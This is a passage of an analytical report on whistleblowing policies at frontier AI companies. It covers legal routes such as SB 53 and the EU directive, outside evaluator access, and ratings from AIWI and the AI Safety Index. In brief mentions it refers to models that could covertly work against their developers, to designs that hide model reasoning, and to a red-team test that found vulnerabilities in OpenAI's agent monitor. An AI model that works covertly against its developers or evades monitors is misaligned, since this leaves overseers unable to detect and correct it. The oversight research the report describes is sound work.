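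OpenAI could fix this by having an outside lawyer or a board committee review any proposed dismissal of someone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. The reviewer would see the evidence, check whether others had kept their jobs after doing the same thing, and make sure the employee received written reasons. Employees might raise trivial concerns to gain a year of extra protection from dismissal, and a real leaker would stay on the payroll for longer. The company could suspend a suspected leaker's access on full pay during the review, so the delay need not expose any secrets.

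Without such a review, other employees have to guess which account is true. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of employees. But anyone who thinks it even fairly likely that the three lost their jobs for their views has a reason to keep quiet, whether or not OpenAI retaliated. AIWI advises people considering an internal report to look at how the company has treated those who raised concerns before, and OpenAI employees who do so will now find this case.

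### Pressure from Congress and California

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November for 11 sets of questions, but they can't compel answers by letter. None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued.

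California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and accused the company of obstructing the state's inquiries (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had been transparent about the attack and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

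OpenAI's policy names the Attorney General as an outside authority, so the company's promise of protection covers an employee who tells his office in good faith what she knows about the attack. If she gives the same facts to METR without authorisation, OpenAI can treat it as misconduct.

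## Taking a concern outside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow staff to take concerns to public authorities, but OpenAI's clause covers more. OpenAI promises to protect anyone who takes a concern to an outside authority in good faith. This includes AI Safety Concerns, so the person reporting doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The authorities include legislatures, so an engineer could write to a congressional committee. Anthropic's published policy protects reports to government authorities about potential violations of law, so an employee with a concern about something lawful can't rely on that clause.

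### Broken promises that may be legal

Suppose Anthropic gave an unredacted Risk Report to 150 employees instead of the 200 that its RSP requires. Staff could report this internally as noncompliance. Whether an employee could also safely tell the California Attorney General depends mostly on whether the same rule appears in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow. If it doesn't, the employee has almost nowhere outside the company to report the breach.

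The engineer concerned about the loosened biological weapons filter is better placed. SB 53 requires the published framework to address catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, so the compliance framework, like the RSP, probably covers the safeguard. She would still have to find the relevant passage and check that the change contradicted it.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can also break the law by what it says about that promise, since SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Federal consumer law bans deceptive business practices and might apply too, but a regulator would have to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

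The employee doesn't need to be right about all this, because reasonable cause is enough, and two overlapping frameworks from the same company are easy to confuse. But she would be relying on a court to find her mistake reasonable.

Whether SB 53 covers a report by an OpenAI employee can depend on whether the company uses its Preparedness Framework to satisfy the Act. This matters less to its staff because OpenAI says they may use the Attorney General's hotline for breaches of the Act and for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". OpenAI sets no threshold of 50 casualties for these issues, so its promise covers more reports than SB 53 does.

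### Where official reports go

| Route | Who can use it | Anonymity | Published usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline | Anyone who knows of a possible violation of law | The state must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review | First annual summary of SB 53 reports due in 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public, for critical safety incidents | Reports are exempt from the public records law | First annual summary due in 2027 |
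| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People who learn of a breach through their work with a model provider | Anonymous, with a mailbox for follow-up questions | No public figures |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone who knows of a possible securities violation | Anonymous, but claiming a reward anonymously requires a lawyer | About 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, over half from two people |

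The Attorney General is the most useful recipient for most reports under SB 53, because only that office can sue for the Act's civil penalties. The office's hotline is much older than the Act and serves every industry, and California law requires the office to refer calls to the responsible authority. It helps if an employee mentions SB 53 explicitly, because an operator who hears only that an AI company loosened a filter may not know where to send the call.

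SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover contractors, but contractors can still report to the Office of Emergency Services because the Act lets any member of the public do so. The office takes reports of incidents that have already happened, so a contractor who found a dangerous flaw that had harmed nobody would usually have to report it elsewhere. The Act would not protect her from losing her contract in either case.

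The European Commission opened the AI Office's reporting tool in November 2025. Reporters can write in any official EU language and return to the tool's mailbox to answer questions or read updates. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, so a report about a missing risk assessment would reach the body that can demand the documents, whereas a national regulator might have to pass it on. As with a company's reporting line, details that only a few people know could still identify the reporter, and the Office may have to reveal some of what it knows when it questions the developer.

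Staff in Ireland can report a wider range of concerns outside the company. According to OpenAI's appendix, they can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, and the wrongdoings listed under Irish law include actions that endanger health or safety. An engineer in Dublin could therefore report a dangerous release even if it broke no rule, which would be much harder in San Francisco.

### When European law protects going public

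In the United States, OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and SB 53 doesn't protect them. Under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, going to the media or a civil society group can be lawful. OpenAI's appendix summarises the circumstances in which the law may protect it:

- the person reported internally "and/or" to a competent authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit;
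- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy evidence.

The first item could mislead a reader. Article 15 of the Directive requires a report to an authority, either directly or after an internal report. An employee who told only OpenAI, waited three months and then called a newspaper would seem to satisfy the appendix but not the Directive, unless one of the other conditions applied. OpenAI says that the law "may" protect disclosure in these circumstances, but it should still delete the "or", because an employee who relied on it could lose her job.

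The second condition is the most likely to matter for AI safety and the hardest to judge in advance. The Directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example. A model that currently helps users make a pathogen would probably qualify. A worry that next year's model will be hard to control probably wouldn't, since the danger is neither imminent nor obvious to outsiders. In either case, the information must also concern a breach of EU law in an area the Directive covers.

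### Evaluators working inside the company

Since October 2026, Anthropic staff have also been able to talk to evaluators who are neither colleagues nor officials. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that had examined the Hugging Face attack. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

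Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch. An engineer who thinks a test was badly designed could therefore explain why to a METR researcher informally, with the company's approval. This suits concerns that are hard to put into a reporting form, because the researcher is an expert, can look at the same documents, and doesn't need the engineer to allege a violation.

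Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Excluding model architecture is a serious gap. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worried about new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could presumably tell METR that the reasoning had become harder to read, but could not describe the design that caused it. Excluding privileged material could also become a gap if Anthropic's lawyers ran an investigation into a safety failure.

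METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic had more control over earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during its checks. They worked only from the company's internal report, so their experience is little evidence of how Anthropic would react to an embarrassing story from its own staff.

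Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but the arrangement is somewhat weaker. Bank examiners are public officials, and federal law protects bank employees who give them information. METR is a private body that Anthropic chose and could presumably ask to leave, and SB 53's protection doesn't cover reports made to it. An employee who talks to METR doesn't breach her duty of confidentiality, but if her manager punished her for it, she would probably have to rely on the company's promises.

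The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An interview would be better than a conversation at a desk if METR promised not to identify the employee to the company. The reported terms don't mention such a promise. If Anthropic reads drafts to request redactions, a sentence beginning "one employee on the team told us" could lead people there to guess who spoke before METR had published anything. METR could avoid this by confirming the point from documents and leaving the conversation out.

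METR's researchers may also be able to file a report themselves. AIWI read Anthropic's first published policy as letting evaluation organisations use the company's reporting channel. If that is still true, a METR researcher who hears about a skipped evaluation could report it as RSP noncompliance under her own name, so the employee would not have to.

OpenAI has given outsiders less access. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. This was a technical test of one system and did not give staff a way to raise concerns.

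On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the assessments as short and narrowly defined. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an employee with a noncompliance concern would most want an outsider to do.

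Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's team of six can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is reasonable for claims that records can confirm. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring data and publish what it finds without relying on her word. But if she says that an executive told her team to stop asking questions about the monitor, there may be no record, and Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm it. Asking would reveal that somebody had talked, and because only a limited group of researchers is allowed to speak to Apollo, OpenAI might easily guess who.

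| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the evaluators can talk to | Staff generally, with the company's encouragement | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Subjects | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| Publishing what staff say | Subject to narrow redactions | Only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
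| Length | No end date announced | Four months |

All three dismissed researchers criticised the November terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's access. Mikita Balesni recalled that, the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were needed when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support them on this point. thezvi was glad the work was happening and considered the partners credible, but agreed that it fell well short of employee-level access.

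### Advice before reporting

Someone who isn't sure what she has found can ask for advice before going to an authority. AIWI's Third Opinion service is suited to technical questions. Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, lets people deposit information in an encrypted online safe and looks for similar deposits from others. This could help an engineer who has seen only part of a problem, although depositing confidential material could count as misconduct at OpenAI.

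She can be franker with her own lawyer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So she can show a lawyer a filter's settings if she suspects that the company broke SB 53, but the immunity may not cover her if her only complaint is that a lawful threshold is too lax.

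### Whether to report inside first

OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally so that it can understand issues early and deal with them, but the National Whistleblower Center advises potential whistleblowers to avoid internal channels that company lawyers handle. The centre's co-founder, Stephen Kohn, was a lawyer in the SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts. Both sides stand to gain from their advice. Lawyers like Kohn earn fees when whistleblowers take cases outside, and companies avoid lawsuits and bad publicity when they don't.

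The centre gives this advice because a company's lawyers represent the company. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that conversations between employees and company lawyers can be privileged, and the privilege belongs to the company. The engineer who describes the loosened filter to an OpenAI lawyer may later be unable to obtain the notes of her interview.

Harry Barko, a former employee of the military contractor KBR, alleged fraud on government contracts in Iraq and asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the records could be privileged if getting legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation, even though KBR's own compliance programme required it and non-lawyers conducted many of the interviews.

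Reporting to Compliance instead of Legal at OpenAI may therefore not be enough, because Security Legal leads some investigations and lawyers could take over a serious case from any team. At Anthropic, reports of RSP noncompliance go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a scientist, so the centre's objection applies less directly. Privilege covers what she told the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so she can still tell the Attorney General that the filter changed two days before launch.

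The companies' argument is strongest when the problem is urgent and someone inside can fix it, since a regulator can't reset a filter the same afternoon. It is also strong for disputes about judgment, such as whether a threshold is too high or a test too weak, because outside authorities often lack both the expertise and the legal power to settle them. At Anthropic, an evaluator from METR can now give a good second opinion on such questions. For a breach of a voluntary commitment, the internal channel may be the only one where someone has to respond.

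The centre's argument is much stronger when the concern is that the company lied, destroyed evidence or punished someone, or when the senior people who would decide the outcome are the people she is accusing. Reporting internally first would give them time to prepare, and if the report carried her name, she would be the first person suspected of contacting the regulator when its letter arrived. In these cases she should speak to her own lawyer, then write to the authority, and tell the company later or not at all.

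For securities violations, the order in which an employee reports affects her legal rights. Since the *Digital Realty* ruling, an employee who fears that her company is misleading investors has stronger protection against retaliation if she writes to the SEC before she tells a manager, or on the same day. If she has already reported internally, she can still report to the SEC within 120 days and have the agency use the date of her internal report when it considers her for a reward.

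For many concerns she can report both inside and outside the company. At OpenAI she can send Compliance the record of the filter change and call the Attorney General's hotline the same day. But an outside inquiry may bring in the company's lawyers when the problem could have been fixed quickly, and colleagues may become more guarded with her. If the breach is minor and the team is already fixing it, she might reasonably wait before reporting it outside.

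The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had done what the company asks, and the executives turned them down. After that, the Attorney General was the better person to tell, if the employees could connect the missing monitoring to OpenAI's published framework or to a danger on the scale that SB 53 requires.

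## Campaigns to publish the policies, and outside assessments of them

An employee deciding whether to report a concern internally or externally needs to know what her company would do with an internal report. OpenAI's staff can read their company's policy on a public website without telling anyone. At most frontier developers, the policy is on internal systems, where looking it up may leave a record. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers partly on how they treat people who raise concerns.

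### The Publish Your Policies campaign

AIWI launched the campaign on 30 July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). They included Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. By January 2026 the campaign had more than 35 signatories.

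The campaign asks companies to publish their reporting policies, which AIWI calls Level 1 or policy transparency, and evidence of how their systems work in practice, which it calls Level 2 or effectiveness transparency. This evidence could include how many reports arrive, how many reporters complain of retaliation, and whether staff trust the channel. AIWI regards Level 1 as the minimum and Level 2 as a goal for every AI company. A company that only announces that it has a policy and gives a hotline number is at Level 0.

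AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, lists what a company should publish under Level 1. The list includes investigation deadlines, an appeal process, guarantees of independence, most of the rules whose breach staff can report, and a clear statement that the policy creates rights individuals can enforce. The page marks OpenAI as meeting Level 1 although OpenAI's policy has no appeal process and no such statement. AIWI describes the items as examples, so the rating doesn't contradict the list, but a company could reach Level 1 with a fairly thin policy.

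The levels measure only openness. A company could publish everything, including figures showing that most of its whistleblowers were unhappy, and still score highly.

### The case for publishing

AIWI argues that insiders will often be the only people who can see a danger, as the Right to Warn signatories also argued. It adds that most people raise concerns with their employer first, as did three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. If AI staff do the same, much depends on internal channels that the public knows little about.

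The next claim is that staff don't know or trust those channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that "a large share" did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the internal whistleblowing training. If so, employees at that company could not take the training without alerting managers they might need to report.

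This evidence is suggestive but weak. AIWI's page doesn't state how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity probably distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. A company could also teach employees the rules through better training instead of publishing them. But publication, unlike training, lets an employee study the rules without anyone at work finding out. It also helps former employees, contractors and people considering a job offer, who may have no access to the intranet.

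AIWI also argues that outsiders can't judge a system unless they can read about it. It cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that found stark differences in the quality of their systems and ranked Google among the bottom three.

The answers that companies gave to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 are better evidence. The institute asked whether their policies protected staff who went to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the strongest answer, that they protected such disclosures under every condition listed. OpenAI added a note that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies, which is a much narrower promise. Its published policy treats leaks of confidential information to the media as misconduct, so its answer was too generous. Nobody outside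 Google can check Google's answer in the same way.

The last part of the argument is that publishing policies improves them, but the research AIWI cites doesn't directly test this. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. In a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting lines, a third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss.

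Both findings suggest that companies benefit when staff use internal channels, although well-run companies may simply receive more reports and fewer fines. Neither study tested whether publishing a policy makes staff more likely to use the channel. The argument for publishing also depends on outside readers finding faults and the company correcting them, and the main example of that is OpenAI.

AIWI also claims that publishing a reporting policy does not hurt a company competitively, since the procedure contains no trade secrets. This seems right. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro all publish their policies, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Volkswagen and Apple published their policies only after scandals or pressure.

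### Why companies keep their policies private

The Future of Life Institute asks every company that keeps its policy private to explain why, and the answers have been short. In the summer 2025 survey, xAI wrote that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees", which does not explain why outsiders shouldn't read it. xAI left the explanation blank in the next edition and did not return the 2026 survey.

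Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it had a public whistleblowing policy, citing Google's public code of conduct and mentioning "several internal policies" on whistleblowing. The institute still recorded the company as having no public policy. According to Fortune (2025), however, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, gave Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. He was presumably referring to Google's survey answers, which were detailed but do not replace the text of the policy.

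Meta answered the whistleblowing questions for the first time in 2026. When asked for its reasons, the company said that its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to all personnel and that its code of conduct summarises the policy for outsiders. Anthropic's policy was private in late 2025, but the company told the institute that it expected to share more soon. It published the RSP policy that December. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in both 2025 surveys.

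Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that an AI company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He didn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

Companies could argue against publication more strongly than they have by pointing to legal risk, since regulators and customers can hold a company to its public promises. A cautious lawyer might respond by removing promises from the policy, which would leave staff worse off. OpenAI's record offers some support for this worry, since its ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters disappeared from the main text between the two published versions. But the same revision added deadlines and a category of safety concerns, and overall OpenAI's staff have more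 promises in writing than they had in 2024.

Publishing a careful, well-organised policy may also lead employees to trust a channel that works badly, which could leave them worse off than colleagues who were suspicious from the start. AIWI accepts that a good policy doesn't guarantee a good system, so it also asks for Level 2. This risk is a good reason to publish more than the policy, but a weak reason to publish nothing, because keeping a policy private doesn't make the channel safer.

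### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

OpenAI was the only company with a published policy when the campaign began, so AIWI could assess only OpenAI's. AIWI measured the 2024 text against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and used the Future of Life Institute's survey data to compare the text with what OpenAI said about its practice. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who leads the group behind ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems; Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst; Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer; and Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee who campaigns for whistleblowers.

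The reviewers praised OpenAI's policy for covering contractors, offering several channels and mentioning federal authorities. They also listed seven priority issues they thought would deter a well-informed employee from using the system for safety concerns. OpenAI's January 2026 revision changed some of these and left others alone.

| Issue in the 2024 text | Position in the 2026 text |
|---|---|
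| The legal team controlled the process | Compliance coordinates it, but its independence from Legal is unclear |
| No independent governance or oversight | No details that would show independence |
| No monitoring of the system and no public reporting on it | Unchanged |
| No commitment to keep reporters informed | Deadlines for misconduct reports |
| Unclear whether staff could enforce the protections | Unchanged |
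| Confusing scope and recipients | A separate category for AI Safety Concerns |
| No account of how the company keeps identities confidential | A rule on consent, in the European appendix only |

AIWI found that the revision "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that it considered critical. AIWI describes two of those three critical improvements, the larger role for Compliance and the new category for safety concerns, as only partly resolving the problem. The revision must therefore have done little or nothing to address the other two critical recommendations.

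It is also unclear how much AIWI influenced the changes. It sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company, but by AIWI's own account, OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the findings arrived. SB 53 may also have prompted the changes, since it took effect 11 days before the date on the new policy, which refers to the Act. AIWI may still have influenced the draft, particularly the deadlines, which closely match its complaint that reporters heard nothing back. Only OpenAI could show what the draft contained before AIWI's letter.

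The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's decision to publish. Koch welcomed it as a step that no regulator or scandal had forced. But California had passed SB 53 before Anthropic published, and the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, encourages publication. The campaign was one of several reasons to publish.

AIWI cautioned that the seven issues don't make OpenAI's system weaker than its competitors', and thought that companies that hadn't published their policies were unlikely to have stronger systems. That is a reasonable guess, though a company might keep a good policy private out of habit or caution. In January 2026, AIWI described its assessment of the new text as a draft and promised a fuller evaluation against international standards and California law. It said it would send that evaluation to OpenAI for comment before publishing it.

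### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine developers and 37 indicators. Seven independent experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. Three of the four governance and accountability indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

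The institute's staff assess the quality of the policy by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10. They took most of the items from ISO 37002, the EU Directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added four about AI safety. An item scores 0 if the institute has no information about it. The items are in five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group scores, so each of the four AI items counts for twice as much as each of the eight items on reporting channels.

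| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions (4) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
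| Main evidence | Published policy | Published policy | Survey answers | Survey answers and harassment policy | 2025 survey answers |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy allows questions and answers through the Integrity Line and the company scored 10 on this item in the previous edition. Restoring that 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Google has 9 for AI-specific provisions, although it scored 10 on all four items in that group. Correcting this would raise Google's overall score to about 5.8 and put it first.

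A larger problem is that the institute scores some companies on their published policies and others on their own descriptions of unpublished ones. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all claimed to protect staff who made disclosures to outsiders, including journalists. On the 2026 item for public disclosure, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. Google did better than the two companies that had published their policies because it has published no text that could contradict its answer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

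However, it doesn't apply that assumption consistently. Google also claimed in 2025 that it acknowledged reports within seven days and reached an outcome within 90, and told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed, but Google scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Anthropic's perfect score for AI-specific provisions is also hard to derive from its published policy, which covers only noncompliance with the RSP. The score probably reflects the broader policies that Anthropic described in the survey but hasn't published.

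The scores are more useful for finding weaknesses that the companies share. All nine scored 0 for measuring whether their systems work and for monitoring retaliation for a year after an investigation. As in the previous edition, no company scored above 0 for independent certification or for rules on keeping and deleting reports. Only Google scored anything for an appeal process. Across the five items on governance and quality checks, only Meta earned any points, scoring 10 for training. A zero can mean that a company does nothing or that it doesn't disclose what it does, but the effect is much the same for a reporter deciding whether to trust the channel.

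### Written policies and track records

The experts' grades for governance and accountability vary more across companies than the policy scores do. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−, while the other four failed. Company structure also affects these grades, but the panel's comments show that past treatment of critics mattered a great deal.

Meta is the clearest case of a company's conduct undermining its policy score. Its policy scored 4.7, not far below the leaders, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The experts concluded that this and other cases of suppressing dissent undermined Meta's score. Meta employees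 would probably take more notice of the arbitration than of the policy.

Other entries are harder to interpret. The institute lists OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as its reason. It also lists a retaliation claim by a senior Google saleswoman in London, and notes that the judge later dismissed all her claims. Such complaints are evidence of a dispute but don't settle who was right, and companies with many employees and a lot of press coverage will have more of them. The institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and the experts disagreed about whether that counted in the companies' favour.

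The evidence stops in early June, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. The institute tells its experts to give recent cases twice the weight of older ones, and its standard of good practice includes having no credible retaliation case in the past two years.

The index and AIWI's assessment also aren't independent of each other. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality and had used the institute's survey data when it assessed OpenAI. If both find the same weakness in a policy, that should count as less than two separate confirmations.

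### What each developer has published

The table is current as of mid-2026. "In part" means outsiders can read some of the rules but not the main whistleblowing policy or all of the policies that apply.

| Developer | Published? | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In full | The Raising Concerns Policy, with country-specific rules |
| Anthropic | In part | The policy on RSP noncompliance; a broader whistleblowing policy is internal |
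| Google DeepMind | In part | Google's code of conduct, with channels and a ban on retaliation |
| Meta | In part | A code of conduct, a harassment policy and a link to the reporting line |
| Microsoft | In part | Annual whistleblowing statistics |
| xAI | No | A statement that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |
| Mistral | No | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel |
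| Alibaba | No | A code of ethics that mentions whistleblower rules |
| DeepSeek | No | Nothing found |

The two outside groups disagree about Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute says only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but in June 2026 AIWI's table still marked Anthropic "No" at Level 1. AIWI may have decided that a policy limited to the RSP isn't enough, since it had called the publication partial. Or the page may be out of date, because its text still describes OpenAI as the only exception. Anthropic confirmed to the institute in 2026 that its internal policy covers violations of law, of company policies and of its own standards.

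Meta told the institute that it was developing another procedure for reports about AI. The procedure will cover noncompliance with Meta's safety framework and "specific and substantial" dangers from catastrophic risks, which is the wording of SB 53. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

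This plan has an apparent conflict of interest, because the Chief AI Officer runs the work that many of the reports would be about. Meta's description includes no exception for reports that accuse him, though the full procedure may contain one. If Meta published the procedure, its staff and outside reviewers could check before anyone had to rely on it.

The institute doesn't grade Microsoft, but names it alongside Volkswagen and Siemens as a large company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics. None of the six AI developers in AIWI's table publishes such statistics, and AIWI rates only OpenAI as having reached the level it considers the minimum.

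## Measuring whether the channel works

SB 53 requires large developers to report to their directors quarterly, so a company that publishes no figures about its reporting channel may still have them. Directors who learn that the channel received two concerns last quarter have to judge whether that number is good.

### What a count of reports can mean

The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and how likely they are to report each one. The boards of two developers could each see two reports in a year, even if staff at one noticed 100 problems and reported 2% of them while staff at the other noticed four and reported half.

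A count of zero is just as ambiguous. Perhaps nothing went wrong or staff fixed every problem in conversation, but perhaps nobody knew the channel existed or everyone was afraid to use it. In *Research*, an article on the website of NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch recall compliance officers telling them that many executives aimed for zero reports. The professors point out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the system.

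To separate these explanations, a company needs information from outside the channel. It could take the breaches that auditors or incident teams found and check how many of them staff had already reported. If staff had reported two out of ten, the channel would probably be catching about a fifth of what goes wrong. In its 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short but did not mention whether an employee had reported any of them through the noncompliance channel.

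### The usual measures and the vendors' benchmarks

Most benchmarks come from companies that sell reporting systems. The largest set is from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The table gives NAVEX's medians, except for the retaliation figure, which is a share of all reports.

| Measure | NAVEX, 2025 (vendor data) | A high value could mean | A low value could mean |
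|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | Staff trust the channel, or a lot is going wrong | Little is going wrong, or staff don't know of the channel or fear it |
| Share that are anonymous | 55% | Staff fear exposure, or the web form is convenient | Staff are happy to give their names, or doubt that the line is anonymous |
| Share that investigators substantiate | 44% | Good reports and thorough investigations, or staff who report only what they can prove | Weak reports, or weak investigations |
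| Days from receipt to closure | 28 | Difficult cases, or too few investigators | Quick fixes, or cases closed too early |
| Retaliation complaints | 1.2% of reports | More retaliation, or more confidence that complaining helps | Little retaliation, or victims who have given up |
| Staff who know of and trust the channel | None given | A good system, or a survey that distrustful staff ignored | A poor system, or a good one that nobody has explained |

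The first figure varies widely. A tenth of the organisations received 0.3 reports per 100 employees or fewer, and another tenth received 13.6 or more. It also depends on what a company counts. Organisations that tracked only their web form and hotline had a median of 1.06, while those that also logged emails and conversations had 2.36. A developer whose staff raise most concerns on Slack could therefore have a low or high figure depending on whether it logs those messages.

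NAVEX also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 300 staff is included only if it receives at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees, twice the median. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much people report, especially at small companies.

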